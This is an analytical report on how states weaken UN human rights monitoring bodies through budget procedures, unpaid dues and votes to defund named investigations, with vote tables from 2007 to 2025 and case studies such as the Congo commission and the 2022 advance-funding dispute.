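# How States Weaken UN Monitoring Bodies by Withholding Money and Staff, and How an AI Verification Body Could Be Funded

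## How UN monitoring bodies get their money and staff

In February 2025 the UN Human Rights Council, an elected body of 47 states, agreed to set up a commission of inquiry into massacres, sexual violence and other abuses in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. Four months later the commission still could not begin work because the UN human rights office had no money to start it, according to Reuters' *Funding crisis stalls UN probe into possible war crimes in Congo* (2025).

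A monitoring body is an international body that investigates, inspects or reports on whether states keep their obligations. The Congo commission is one, as are the inspectorates that check nuclear material and chemical weapons. They all need a legal mandate, money and staff. For a UN human rights investigation, diplomats in Geneva agree the mandate, but the money and staff depend on a budget that other diplomats negotiate in New York some months later. A state that fails to stop the mandate in Geneva can therefore still oppose the budget in New York.

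### From mandate to approved budget

*Budget Battles at the UN* (Datt 2025) is the most detailed account of this process. Datt wrote it for the International Service for Human Rights, an advocacy group that wants more money for the UN's human rights work. Datt interviewed 37 diplomats, officials and experts and read unpublished negotiating drafts.

An investigation starts with a resolution, which the Council cannot adopt without a cost estimate. UN budget officials issue the estimate within 48 hours of receiving a draft. Similarly, under the General Assembly's Rule 153, as given in the United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)*, no Assembly committee may recommend spending without an estimate from the Secretary-General. The sums are often small. A copy of the Reuters report on the website Qiraat African gives the Congo commission's budget as about $3.9 million,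 roughly a tenth of one per cent of the UN's regular budget, which pays for the organisation's core work.

The estimate must then be added to that budget, but the Secretary-General publishes his proposal for the following calendar year in April or May, before two of the Council's three annual sessions. For years officials handled this by submitting a supplementary request, known as the revised estimates, at the end of the year. Under a three-year trial that began with the 2025 budget, they may include mandates that the Council will probably renew in the main proposal. An investigation that has to start in the same year often also needs a commitment authority, which is permission to spend before the Assembly approves the money. Officials charge that spending to a contingency fund equal to 0.75% of the budget, or about $26 million at the 2026 level.

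Every request goes next to the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions, whose 21 members sit, at least formally, as individuals rather than as government delegates. This is the first stage at which a few people can seriously damage an investigation, because the Advisory Committee can recommend fewer posts or less money, and its recommendations take effect unless the Fifth Committee explicitly decides otherwise. Once the Advisory Committee has recommended a cut, states that want the money back have to win an agreement to restore it, while supporters of the cut need to do nothing. Datt found that the Advisory Committee recommends deeper cuts for human rights than for development.

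The Fifth Committee is the General Assembly's budget committee. All 193 member states belong to it, and it negotiates the regular budget between October and December, mostly in closed meetings that leave no public record. Since 1986 it has tried to decide by consensus, a practice it adopted after the United States passed a law that would have reduced American payments unless the largest contributors got more say over the budget. Under consensus, any delegation that holds out can block the restoration of a post, because the Advisory Committee's figure stands if there is no agreement. According to Datt, however, the Fifth Committee last got a regular budget through its main session without a vote in 2006.

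The last political step is the vote of the full Assembly. Article 17 of the United Nations Charter gives the Assembly the power to approve the budget and divide the expenses among the members. Article 18 gives each member one vote and requires decisions on "budgetary questions" to pass by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. The Assembly's rules of procedure extend the two-thirds requirement to amendments and leave abstentions out of the count.

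The two-thirds requirement makes it hard to remove an investigation's funding in open session. In December 2025 Russia proposed an amendment on the resources for certain Human Rights Council resolutions. The amendment lost by 84 votes to 14, with 53 abstentions, according to United Nations coverage of the meeting. Russia would have needed 66 of the 98 votes cast.

The two-thirds rule does not always protect the investigation, though. Any member may ask the Assembly to vote separately on one part of a budget text, and if another member objects, a simple majority decides. If the text is split, that part needs a two-thirds majority to stay in, so opponents with just over a third of the votes could remove it. In December 2025 that would have taken 33 votes. Russia's side had only 14, and the investigations' supporters had enough votes to refuse a split anyway.

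In a legal opinion about where the Assembly should hold a session, UN lawyers advised that a decision does not become a budgetary question merely because it costs money. The Assembly can therefore create an investigation by a simple majority and then fail to get the two-thirds majority it needs to pay for it.

### From approved budget to working team

The Assembly approves an appropriation, which is permission to spend, but the cash has to come from the members. Each January the UN sends every member a letter stating its assessed contribution, or dues, with payment due within 30 days. A member whose arrears reach two full years' dues can lose its Assembly vote under Article 19 of the Charter, but smaller arrears can still do a good deal of harm.

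The scale of assessments sets each member's share of the regular budget. The Assembly revises it every three years, using a formula that starts from gross national income and adjusts for debt and population. No member pays less than 0.001% or more than 22%, and the ceiling lowers only the United States' share. China has paid 20% since 2025, up from 5.2% in 2013–2015. The United Nations put the approved regular budget for 2026 at $3.45 billion. The American share of that is about $760 million, the Chinese share about $690 million and the minimum share about $35,000.

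States can therefore influence the budget both by voting on it and by withholding their payments. The United States has one vote, the same as a country that pays the minimum, but it can withhold more than a fifth of the regular budget without any other state's agreement.

Money also comes from two sources outside the regular budget. The first is the peacekeeping budget, which the Fifth Committee negotiates separately, in June, and for which members pay separate dues. It matters for monitoring because some human rights staff work inside peacekeeping missions. The second is voluntary contributions, which UN documents call extrabudgetary. They supplied 61.4% of the human rights office's funds in 2024, and donors had earmarked 65% of that money for purposes they chose.

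The regular budget is supposed to cover everything that member states order the office to do, but the office also uses voluntary contributions and reserves to fill gaps. Datt reports that in 2020 it appears to have used voluntary money for nearly a quarter of its mandated activities. The High Commissioner for Human Rights said in a speech republished by ReliefWeb that the fact-finding mission that preceded the Congo commission "could only operate by using our reserve funds". Voluntary money can keep an investigation running when dues fall short, but donors can withdraw it at will, and an investigation funded by a few governments is easier to portray as their project.

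If states pay their dues late or not at all, the UN Secretariat releases less cash than the Assembly approved. In 2024 the human rights office received 87% of its approved regular budget, although nobody had voted to cut it.

Recruitment comes last, and it is slow even when the money is available. A post in the approved budget can stay empty for months because of a hiring freeze, or because the office can offer only short contracts that experienced investigators will not move to Geneva for. The Council creates the investigations but has little power over hiring. In October 2025 it asked for the Congo commission's secretariat "as soon as possible" in resolution 60/22 (UN Human Rights Council, 2025). In June 2026 DefendDefenders was still hoping for a secretariat with as many staff as other investigations have (*Oral statement*, 2026).

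### How defunding compares with a veto

The veto is a better-known way to stop a UN body than the budget. Under the United Nations Charter, a Security Council decision on anything but procedure needs nine votes and fails if any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. No state has a veto in the Human Rights Council or the General Assembly, so a permanent member that wants to stop an investigation created there has to find other means, as any other state would. The budget is one that all states can use.

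| | Security Council veto | Budget amendment | Cut in committee | Unpaid dues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States needed | One permanent member | Two-thirds of votes cast in the Assembly | A few, if they can prevent consensus on restoring the money | One large payer |
| Visibility | Public vote | Public vote | Closed talks, with only the result published | The missing payment is public, but its effect on one body is hard to trace |
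| Can it be partial? | No, the draft passes or fails | Yes, down to one investigation | Yes, down to one post | Yes in amount, though the payer does not choose which office loses |
| Reversal | A new draft, which the same state can veto again | The next annual budget | The next annual budget, if states agree | Payment, at any time |

The amendment is the weakest and most visible of these tools, which partly explains why so much of the fighting happens in committee. Unpaid dues come closest to a veto because one state can act alone, but they are much harder to target than a veto, which stops a single decision. A large unpaid bill slows down every office that relies on the regular budget, including those whose work the non-payer likes.

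The Security Council has no real equivalent to partial defunding. Human Rights Watch's *UN Funding Crisis Threatens Work of Human Rights Council* (2025) says that investigations into abuses in Sudan, Palestine and Ukraine were reportedly working at about 30–60% of capacity in July 2025. All of them still had their mandates, and nobody could identify a date on which they had stopped or a state that had stopped them.

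The table slightly understates how hard it is to reverse the effects of defunding. The Assembly votes a new budget every year, so in principle it can restore a lost post within twelve months. But by then, investigators may be able to find far fewer witnesses and much less evidence.

### Targeted cuts, general shortages and austerity

An investigation can end up with half its staff for several reasons, and the shortage looks the same in each case. Accounts of the UN's troubles tend to conflate these causes, but the differences matter to anyone who wants to prevent another shortage.

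In targeted defunding, a state tries to take money away from a specific monitoring body. Russia's amendment of December 2025 is a clear example because it concerned particular Human Rights Council resolutions. Such attempts leave a record, either a vote or a drafting proposal that names the mandate.

In general withholding, by contrast, a state fails to pay, or pays very late, for reasons that may have nothing to do with monitoring, and the monitoring bodies lose money along with other UN bodies. Datt describes the American cuts of 2025 as indiscriminate. The Congo commission seems to be an example of the effects of general withholding. Reuters traced its shortage to countries that had not paid their contributions in full and to American cuts in foreign aid. The Congolese government wanted the commission to go ahead, and its representative complained in Geneva that the delay made it look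 as if the human rights office considered the investigation unimportant. Someone still has to decide which activities a general shortage will affect, and in July 2025 the Human Rights Council asked the High Commissioner why he had singled out certain ones.

The UN is also practising ordinary austerity, planning to spend less across the board. The Secretary-General's revised proposal for 2026 was 15.1% below the approved budget for 2025, with 18.8% fewer posts, according to Mishra's *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget*. The Assembly reduced the cut to about 7%. For 2027, the Secretary-General has asked for a further cut of 1.2%, according to Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026).

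Datt calls the 2026 proposal disproportionate in its treatment of human rights, and here I think the reader should be careful.

The human rights office stood to lose 15.2%, almost exactly the average. The charge holds only if the office is compared with the development programmes that the proposal protected, or if one believes that a section with just under 7% of the regular budget had nothing to spare. Both are fair arguments about priorities, but neither is evidence that anyone set out to weaken the monitors.

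The same state can fall under more than one of these headings. China pays late without explaining why and also presses the Fifth Committee to cut human rights funding. The United States made a targeted proposal in the 2020 negotiations to remove all $22.3 million of the human rights office's funding for supporting the Human Rights Council. According to Human Rights Watch, Eritrea, Iran, Cuba and Russia were among the states that had not paid their 2025 dues by July of that year and were using the cash crisis to attack investigations or the High Commissioner's office.

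It is therefore safer to classify acts than states. A useful check is to ask what would have happened if every member had paid in full and on time. The Congo commission would probably have started work in 2025, but a post that the Advisory Committee had already cut from the budget would still not exist.

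## How the Advisory Committee and closed negotiations cut budgets

In late 2025 the Secretary-General asked for 25 new posts to carry out the Human Rights Council's decisions from that year. The Advisory Committee recommended 13. In the closed talks that followed, several governments tried to restore the other 12 and China tried to deepen the cut. The Assembly approved 13, according to *UN80 Reform* by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), which also published Datt's study. The Advisory Committee formally only gives advice, but its figure is usually the best guide to what a monitoring body will get.

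### How a recommendation becomes the result

The Advisory Committee normally reports on the proposed budget in August or September. States then settle their positions within regional and political groups. Around the end of November, a delegate acting as facilitator gathers all the changes they want into one working draft, which shows who proposed each change. Most of the bargaining takes place in what diplomats call "informal-informal" consultations, and ambassadors can take over when delegates get stuck. The Assembly must adopt the new budget before the old one runs out at midnight on 31 December.

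Suppose the Secretary-General requests ten posts for an investigation and the Advisory Committee recommends six. In the draft, supporters of the investigation propose ten and a hostile state proposes none. Too many others object for the hostile state to get zero, but it can hold the number to six by refusing to accept any more, because the investigation gets six if there is no consensus. If the supporters hold out for ten, they also end up with six. An opponent therefore loses nothing by making an extreme demand, and the demand may even help by making six posts look like a compromise.

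The drafts from 2019 to 2024 that Datt read fit this pattern. In 2019 Russia proposed halving the human rights office's budget for everything except posts, and Russia and Belarus tried again in 2023. In 2021 China and Russia proposed removing all the money for 17 Council resolutions, most of them on particular countries such as Myanmar, Syria and Ethiopia, and funding the work from voluntary contributions instead. None of these proposals succeeded, but nearly all the proposals to reverse the Advisory Committee's cuts also failed, even though they outnumbered the hostile ones in the main budget every year.

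The consensus practice that gives opponents this power began as a concession to the United States, which was paying 25% of the regular budget in the mid-1980s. A US law, the Kassebaum-Solomon Amendment, threatened to reduce that to 20%, and the Assembly responded with resolution 41/213 on 19 December 1986. Consensus protected the largest contributor from having its money spent by a majority over its objections, but it gave the same protection to every other member, including China, whose share was then in the low single digits, and states that pay the minimum.

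Supporters of an investigation could force a vote to restore its posts. They seldom do, probably because the large Western contributors still want consensus for the same reason as in 1986. The Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' negotiating bloc, has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the Assembly. If the Fifth Committee voted on every disputed budget line, the contributors could expect to lose often on other spending.

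The bloc negotiates the main budget as one group, so its Latin American members, several of which want more human rights funding, first have to argue with China within the group. One Western delegate described a chilling effect when Chinese diplomats were in the room, and a delegate from the Global South told Datt that Africa "will never go against China on human rights" because of the trade-offs involved. Latin American states have been more active on the supplementary request for new Council resolutions, which the bloc does not negotiate as a group.

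### Who sits on the Advisory Committee

The Assembly set up the Advisory Committee in 1946 to give it technical advice. At least three members must be recognised financial experts, but most of the others have come from the Fifth Committee. The Advisory Committee had 16 seats until 2020. In January of that year the Group of 77 and China, with Russian backing, forced a vote on what they regarded as unequal representation, and the Assembly raised the number to 21. Every regional group except the Western one gained seats.

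According to Datt, complaints about the committee's independence grew after it expanded. The expansion is weak evidence of bias, since there was a fair case for adding non-Western members to a body that advises 193 states. The members' working arrangements and sources of pay are better evidence. Only the chair is a full-time, salaried official. Some of the others are paid by their country's mission in New York, and the rest receive a travel and daily allowance from the UN while the committee sits.

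In August 2025 the UN's diplomatic directory listed six of the Advisory Committee's 21 members as mission staff: those from Côte d'Ivoire, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The Indian member was also a Fifth Committee delegate, and so could negotiate over recommendations he or she had helped write. China was not among the six, and four of them came from states that usually defend human rights funding, so the conflict of interest is not limited to one political camp.

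Several of Datt's interviewees said that some members take instructions from their governments. They most often named the Chinese and Russian members. A former member said that some colleagues had sometimes acted for their states. Interviewees also recalled that the Chinese member tried to have China's auditor, rather than France's, take over the audit of the human rights office, but the committee did not recommend this.

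Outsiders have little chance of checking such claims. The Advisory Committee decides by the "preponderance of views", as determined by its chair, rather than by consensus, and it publishes no working methods. A government that gets a cut into the report at this stage therefore leaves no trace of having wanted it, whereas a proposal in the Fifth Committee's draft is marked with the name of its proposer.

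The Assembly has tried to fix this. In 2015 it asked for a report on the committee's working conditions, which led to a draft code of conduct forbidding members to seek or receive instructions from any government. States could not reach consensus on the code. Attempts in 2022 and 2023 to get a new assessment of the committee also failed.

### What the ISHR study found, and how firmly

Datt's interviews ran from July 2024 into 2025. Of the 37 interviewees, 26 were current or former diplomats, UN officials or members of UN budget bodies, including 15 serving Fifth Committee delegates from all five regional groups. The other 11 were researchers, legislative aides and civil society experts. All spoke anonymously. Datt also asked to meet the Chinese and Russian delegations, but Russia declined and China did not reply.

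The unpublished drafts are more reliable evidence than the interviews because they name the proposer. Human Rights Watch's *UN Member Countries Should Resist Defunding of Human Rights* (2023) cites one of these drafts, a Fifth Committee working document in which Sudan proposed removing all the money for a fact-finding mission. Datt found the same proposal in the 2023 draft. Both organisations campaign for human rights funding, so they are not neutral, but a proposal to approve no resources is hard to misread.

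| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Recommended cuts of about 1–4% for human rights and under 0.6% for development | Public budget reports |
| Advisory Committee opposed 124 of 312 requested posts | Public budget reports |
| China and Russia proposed to defund named Council resolutions | Unpublished drafts that name both states |
| China wrote the human rights proposals of the Group of 77 and China | Anonymous interviews; the drafts name only the group |
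| Advisory Committee members take instructions from governments | Anonymous interviews |
| Some states use questions to obstruct the human rights office | Anonymous interviews |

For each budget from 2021 to 2025, the Advisory Committee recommended cutting the human rights section by between 1.2% and 4.0%, and the development sections by between 0.04% and 0.56%. Human rights accounted for 22.5% of all the cuts the Committee recommended for the 2024 budget, although the section received only 5.4% of the money that year.

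The Advisory Committee also opposed 124 of the 312 new posts that the human rights office requested over the same five budgets, with the yearly share ranging from 30% to 60%. The Fifth Committee reversed only two of the Advisory Committee's staffing recommendations. One concerned the treaty bodies, the expert committees that monitor human rights treaties and hear complaints from individuals. The office requested nine temporary positions to handle a growing number of complaints. The Advisory Committee opposed five of them, and the Fifth Committee restored one.

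These figures show unequal treatment but do not establish a motive. The human rights section was growing quickly, from 4.0% of the regular budget in 2021 to 6.9% in 2025, and a committee looking for savings will find more in a section that keeps asking for new staff. The Advisory Committee also accepted about 190 of the 312 posts. A fairer test would compare how often the committee refuses new posts in each section.

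Growth can't explain everything, though. Datt found seven cases in which the Advisory Committee recommended more money than the Secretary-General had requested, so the committee wasn't interested only in austerity. Four of the cases concerned development and none concerned human rights. In the 2024 budget, for example, it recommended nearly $700,000 more for the Development Account, a fund that the Group of 77 and China strongly support.

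### The 2022 dispute over advance funding

In 2022 a disagreement about bookkeeping nearly left 16 mandates without money. The Advisory Committee had complained in 2021 that leaving Council resolutions to the year-end supplementary request made the total cost of human rights work hard to see, and suggested combining the requests. In November 2021 the Secretariat sent delegates a short unpublished document describing two ways to do this. The Assembly endorsed the Committee's recommendation, and the Secretary-General took this as permission to proceed.

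In April 2022 the Secretary-General put $31.7 million for the 16 mandates, including those on Ukraine, Myanmar, Syria and Venezuela, into his main budget proposal for 2023. The Council had adopted seven of the resolutions in March, and he expected it to renew the other nine later in the year. UN officials called the method frontloading.

The Advisory Committee then recommended that he take all 16 out and ask for the money again in the supplementary request. He left them in, and his supplementary request in November covered only 41 newer resolutions and decisions, at a cost of $18.5 million. The 16 mandates therefore appeared only in the document the Advisory Committee wanted to remove them from. If its recommendation had taken effect by default, they would have had no funding in either document, and nobody would have had to argue against investigating Myanmar or Ukraine.

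States disagreed about whether the Secretary-General had acted properly. Some thought an advisory body could not order him to rearrange his budget. Others thought a few pages sent in answer to a question did not amount to a mandate, and several developing countries told Datt privately that this was their only objection. China argued publicly that states should agree on a mandate before funding it. This was a fair objection to the nine expected renewals, but not to the other seven resolutions, which the Council had already adopted.

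Several delegates also told Datt that the Advisory Committee's chair had departed from normal practice by adopting a minority view that the Chinese and Russian members had pushed. The delegates knew of no earlier case. The committee deliberates in private, so this remains an allegation.

The talks ended in a vote on 30 December. Czechia, speaking for the European Union, moved an amendment to give the Council's work the $51.6 million that the Secretary-General had requested for 57 resolutions and decisions. Russia opposed the amendment and demanded a vote, but it passed by 84 to 19, with 50 abstentions. China complained that the amendment challenged the Advisory Committee's authority.

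Besides winning the 16 mandates, the supporters defeated cuts recommended by the Advisory Committee that would have halved the staff and budget of a new commission of inquiry on Iran (Global Issues, *China and Russia Fail to Defund UN Human Rights Work*, 2023). Accepting the Advisory Committee's recommendations had become the standard compromise between Western and developing states, according to the same commentary, but this time the Fifth Committee rejected them. A large enough coalition can therefore block such cuts if it is prepared to give up consensus.

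In 2023 the Advisory Committee and the Assembly accepted a method for advance funding, although Russia, Belarus, and the Group of 77 and China had opposed it in the negotiating draft. The method is now in a three-year trial that ends with the 2027 budget, so states will soon have to decide whether to keep it.

### Questions and short contracts

Budget negotiations can also weaken an office by taking up its staff's time, even if its budget stays the same. Before the Advisory Committee writes its report, it sends the Secretariat written questions, and Fifth Committee delegates send their own in the autumn. Datt's interviewees said that the human rights office receives hundreds of questions from the Advisory Committee, some irrelevant. The office has also recently had to prepare 40 to 50 pages of answers for the Fifth Committee. A former budget official there believed that hostile states were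 deliberately using up the office's time, and a delegate from the Global South said that some states repeat a question when they dislike the answer.

This is among the weaker complaints. Both committees exist to scrutinise spending, and 50 pages is not absurd for a budget of about $250 million. It is hard to tell whether the committees are being obstructive or just diligent without knowing how many questions other offices receive.

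Interviewees told Datt that the Chinese and Russian members of the Advisory Committee press for temporary positions with contracts of less than 12 months. A Secretariat official said that the human rights office had lost recruits as a result, especially those from distant countries. When the office cannot get posts at all, it often hires consultants instead.

The recommendation to use short contracts is on record, but the evidence about who asks for them is again anonymous testimony. In December 2025 the Advisory Committee was still advising the office to fill posts with temporary rather than permanent staff, according to ISHR's *States must resist drastic cuts to human rights during hasty budget talks*.

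Short contracts can also lead to later cuts, because they make jobs harder to fill and opponents can then cite the vacancies as proof that the office does not need those jobs. In the 2019 talks, China and Russia pointed out that the office had filled few temporary positions and proposed creating none for 11 Council resolutions. That year the Group of 77 and China also proposed abolishing any post at the office that had been vacant for more than two years.

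### The case for the cuts

China's mission to the UN called Datt's report "groundless", according to the Taipei Times (2025). That is only a denial, but China and other states also make a respectable argument for spending less.

The Council adds mandates at every session and rarely ends any. A former UN official told Datt that under a fixed budget "something has to give". The human rights office's forecasts have also been unreliable. In the 2021 draft, China, Russia and Sri Lanka cited an Advisory Committee finding that the office had used only 77% of the money available under six commitment authorities that year, after overspending on most activities the year before. They wanted the Secretary-General to budget according to real needs. Sri Lanka was the subject of one of the resolutions and had an obvious interest in a smaller budget, but that does not make the Advisory Committee's finding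 wrong.

UN officials reply that the Secretary-General's requests are not padded and that he asks for what it would cost to carry out every mandate in full. One of them told Datt that the Advisory Committee had "become an austerity committee", which was not its job. Underspending also does not necessarily mean that a request was too large, because the UN often receives its cash late and struggles to recruit, so it can fail to spend money that it still needs.

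Western governments share some of the responsibility. Many rich countries support the Secretary-General's policy of zero growth, under which any increase for one part of the UN requires a cut elsewhere. In practice his proposal becomes a ceiling, since delegates find it hard to justify giving an office more than he requested. Some of these countries have also proposed cuts of their own. In 2019 the United States proposed a 5% cut across all the resolutions the Council had adopted that year. In 2022 Japan proposed cutting the human rights office's contractual services by 5%, on top of the 5% cut the Advisory Committee had already recommended. A state that supports an investigation in Geneva and zero growth in New York is asking the office to fund the investigation by cutting its other work.

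### The 2026 budget and the talks on 2027

The latest completed negotiation was unusually hurried at the end. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* records that the Fifth Committee met from 6 October to 30 December 2025. But the Advisory Committee did not report on the Secretary-General's cost-cutting plan until early December, and delegations had less than ten days left when talks on the plan began.

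The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *How to Make Sense of the ACABQ Report on UN80* (2025) presents that report as an endorsement of the reduced budget with minor adjustments, while ISHR called the cuts to human rights drastic. Both descriptions are fair. The Advisory Committee raised the number of posts that the human rights office would lose from 105 to 117. That was a tiny change in a plan that removed about 3,000 posts across the Secretariat, but a noticeable one for the office. The Committee slightly reduced the number of posts lost in the development sections and left the total for peace and security unchanged.

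The 12 additional losses came from refusing new posts in the office's regional branches, which fits the view that the Advisory Committee mainly resists growth. Its reasoning was harder to defend, because it opposed cuts at the UN's Economic Commission for Europe by arguing that many vacancies were already disrupting the work. It did not apply the same reasoning to the human rights office, where 185 posts, or 29% of the total, were vacant.

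The closed talks then followed the usual course. The European Union asked for all the posts the Advisory Committee had opposed. Russia and Belarus proposed to cut another 20% from the office's non-post spending, block a planned regional office in Vienna, and defund 14 Council resolutions connected with inquiries into Belarus, Russia and the war in Ukraine. The Group of 77 and China asked for smaller cuts. The states could not reconcile these positions and settled on the Advisory Committee's recommendations. ISHR attributes this outcome to the extreme Russian and Belarusian demands. The budget resolutions passed without a vote.

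The Fifth Committee handled the 25 posts for new Council mandates separately. Fourteen of them were for a mechanism to collect evidence of crimes in Afghanistan, and the Advisory Committee recommended ten of those (ACABQ, 2025). Seven countries, mostly Latin American, asked for the full amount, and were backed by Cabo Verde, Mauritius and the Maldives, which rarely speak on human rights in the Fifth Committee. China proposed deeper cuts but wanted exceptions for resolutions on access to vaccines and on economic, social and cultural rights, two initiatives it helps to lead. A concern for efficiency alone is unlikely to explain those exceptions. The General Assembly adopted the Advisory Committee's figures on 30 December 2025 in *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

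The Afghanistan mechanism faces further cuts in the talks on the 2027 budget, which the Secretary-General presented to the Fifth Committee on 13 October 2026, according to Global Issues. ISHR's *States must not let budget cuts undermine justice for Afghan women defenders* (2026) reports that he requested 17 posts for the mechanism and that the Advisory Committee has recommended against seven of them. The seven include the interpreters, a legal officer, an information management post and the officer who coordinates security. Together with last year's cuts, losing these posts would leave the mechanism with 31% fewer staff at the end of 2027 than the UN originally planned.

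The cuts would save about $700,000, or roughly 0.02% of the proposed budget. The Council created the mechanism by consensus, so no government has had to vote against collecting evidence of the Taliban's crimes. The Advisory Committee's procedures also make it impossible to tell whether any government asked for the cuts. Unless the Fifth Committee agrees to restore the posts by 31 December, the mechanism will start the year without them.

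## Votes to remove money from named investigations

States that do not get the cuts they want in the closed talks can try again in public. When the talks end, usually in the last days of December, the Fifth Committee holds a formal meeting to adopt the budget texts, where any member can propose that an investigation receive no money. Datt counted 20 votes between 2004 and 2024 that put human rights money at risk. None of them removed the money, and another attempt in December 2025 also failed.

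### How a state forces a vote

The chair presents each text and adopts it unless somebody objects. A state that wants to defund an investigation can interrupt this in three ways. It can submit its own draft resolution before the meeting, as Russia and its allies have done every year since 2022. Their drafts list Human Rights Council resolutions by number and deny them any resources. The state can also propose an oral amendment to a text that delegates have already agreed on, which is Israel's usual method. As a last resort, it can ask for a vote on a whole text, which endangers everything else in it.

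The investigation's defenders are usually the ones who request a recorded vote, because the chair may treat a proposal as accepted if nobody does. In December 2025 an amendment from Qatar passed because nobody requested a vote, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Closure of the work of the Fifth Committee*. Later in the meeting Denmark, speaking for the European Union, asked for a vote on the Russian draft so that states could defeat it.

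A majority can also refuse to consider a proposal. In December 2024 the Group of 77 and China moved to take no action on an Israeli draft on the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The motion passed by 99 votes to 16, with 40 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025*.

A state that loses in committee can try again in the full Assembly, which still has to adopt the texts. Under a procedure agreed in September 2025, the Assembly approves all at once the texts that the committee adopted without a vote, but it votes on any oral amendments first. Russia reintroduced its list as an oral amendment a few hours after the committee rejected it, and again got 14 votes.

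### The results since 2007

The table gives the committee votes, with the votes for defunding first. The figures up to 2024 come from Datt, who does not give abstentions for the two American attempts. The 2025 result comes from the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*.

| Year | Behind the attempt | Target | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
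| 2007 | United States | Main budget resolution as a whole | 1 | 141 | – |
| 2009 | Israel | Fact-finding mission on Gaza | 1 | 137 | 3 |
| 2016 | African Group | Expert on sexual orientation and gender identity | 65 | 82 | 16 |
| 2016 | Israel | Resolution on Israeli settlements | 6 | 151 | 6 |
| 2018 | Israel | Commission of inquiry on the Gaza protests | 4 | 118 | 19 |
| 2019 | Israel | Follow-up to a commission's recommendations | 3 | 128 | 13 |
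| 2020 | United States | Final budget appropriation as a whole | 2 | 151 | – |
| 2021 | Iran | One post supporting the UN expert on Iran | 16 | 70 | 64 |
| 2021 | Israel | Commission of inquiry on the Palestinian territory | 8 | 125 | 34 |
| 2022 | Ethiopia | Commission of experts on Ethiopia | 32 | 71 | 50 |
| 2022 | Russia-led group | 13 Council resolutions | 15 | 80 | 57 |
| 2023 | Sudan | Fact-finding mission on Sudan | 34 | 72 | 38 |
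| 2023 | Russia-led group | 8 Council resolutions | 17 | 73 | 52 |
| 2023 | Israel | Database of businesses in settlements | 3 | 140 | 12 |
| 2024 | Russia-led group | 9 Council resolutions | 15 | 79 | 52 |
| 2024 | Israel | Israel-related resolutions from one Council session | 7 | 136 | 10 |
| 2025 | Russia-led group | 18 Council resolutions | 14 | 85 | 48 |

Only the United States forced a vote on the final appropriation in the 21 years that Datt examined, and the votes it forced were not aimed at an investigation. In 2007 it objected to paying for a review conference on racism, although the same resolution doubled the human rights office's resources. In 2020 it complained of anti-Israel bias in the budget, and it had just lost a Security Council vote on sanctions against Iran.

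Support for the Russia-led lists has hardly changed, whether they named eight resolutions or 18. ISHR's *Defunding human rights*, which analyses the votes from 2018 to 2024, identifies 14 states that regularly vote to defund investigations other than those on the Palestinian territory. Venezuela would probably be the 15th, but it has often lost its vote because of its arrears. Thirty-six states, none of them African, opposed every attempt. Most African and Asian governments abstain.

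Governments that try to cut funding for an investigation of themselves win more votes, largely because their neighbours support them. In 2022, 21 of the 32 votes for Ethiopia's draft came from African states. Only five African states voted for the Russia-led list at the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *Summary record of the second part of the 25th meeting* (2023). The African Group came closest to winning in 2016, after it had opposed the expert on sexual orientation and gender identity in the Human Rights Council and in the Assembly's human rights committee and lost both times.

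ISHR also criticises at least 19 current or former Council members that supported a country investigation in Geneva and then did not vote to protect its funding in New York. The criticism is only partly fair, because a government that wants an inquiry into Sudan but not one into Belarus cannot express that when a single vote covers both. ISHR counts absent states as abstaining, and some of them may simply have had nobody in the room.

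### How safe the money is

The Fifth Committee decides by a simple majority of the votes cast, so when many states abstain, they could change the result by voting. The next table adds every abstention to the votes for defunding. The last column excludes abstentions and gives the share of votes cast that were against defunding, which matters for the Assembly's two-thirds rule.

| Attempt | For defunding if all abstainers switched | Against | Actual share against defunding |
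|---|---|---|---|
| African Group, 2016 | 81 | 82 | 56% |
| Iran, 2021 | 80 | 70 | 81% |
| Ethiopia, 2022 | 82 | 71 | 69% |
| Russia-led list, 2022 | 72 | 80 | 84% |
| Sudan, 2023 | 72 | 72 | 68% |
| Russia-led list, 2023 | 69 | 73 | 81% |
| Russia-led list, 2024 | 67 | 79 | 84% |
| Russia-led list, 2025 | 62 | 85 | 86% |

Ethiopia's draft would have passed in committee, and so would Iran's amendment against a single post. The Sudan vote would have tied, which counts as a rejection. All four Russia-led lists would still have failed.

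This is a severe test, since Ethiopia would have needed to win over 40 of the 50 abstainers, who had little in common. But in 2016 the African Group would have won if only nine of the 82 states that defended the expert had changed sides. Delegates told Datt that they do not worry about a hostile vote succeeding. Their confidence seems justified for the Russia-led lists, but less so for a motion backed by a whole region.

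A defeat in committee would also be hard to reverse, though no case has tested this. Suppose the committee had voted 82 to 71 for Ethiopia's position and sent the Assembly a budget without money for the commission. The commission's supporters would then have needed two-thirds of the votes cast to restore the money, and they would have had less than half. Ethiopia's side would not have had two-thirds for its own text either, but a deadlock would probably have suited it because the commission would have had no appropriation.

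Judging by the vote counts, a third of the Assembly could sometimes block an investigation's money without winning in committee. The African Group's 65 votes in 2016 were 44% of those cast, enough to defeat the expert's funding if it had needed a two-thirds majority on its own. In 2023, Sudan was three votes short of the third it would have needed. But in both years opponents would first have had to separate the money from the rest of the text, and the defenders had enough votes to prevent that.

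The opponents' other option is to vote down the whole text, including the parts they want. Iran tried something like this in 2021, when it lost its amendment and then called a vote on the entire main budget resolution. The resolution passed with 159 votes in favour and eight abstentions, and no state, including Iran, voted against it. Money for the investigations is therefore safest in the same resolution as money that their opponents need.

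### Whether a budget committee may judge a mandate

Each year the European Union argues that the Council and other bodies create mandates, and that the Fifth Committee must provide enough money to carry them out. In 2025 Denmark added that it was "immaterial" whether a mandate had passed by consensus or by a vote. If the committee could reconsider mandates, every investigation would need approval twice, the second time in budget talks that include the government under investigation.

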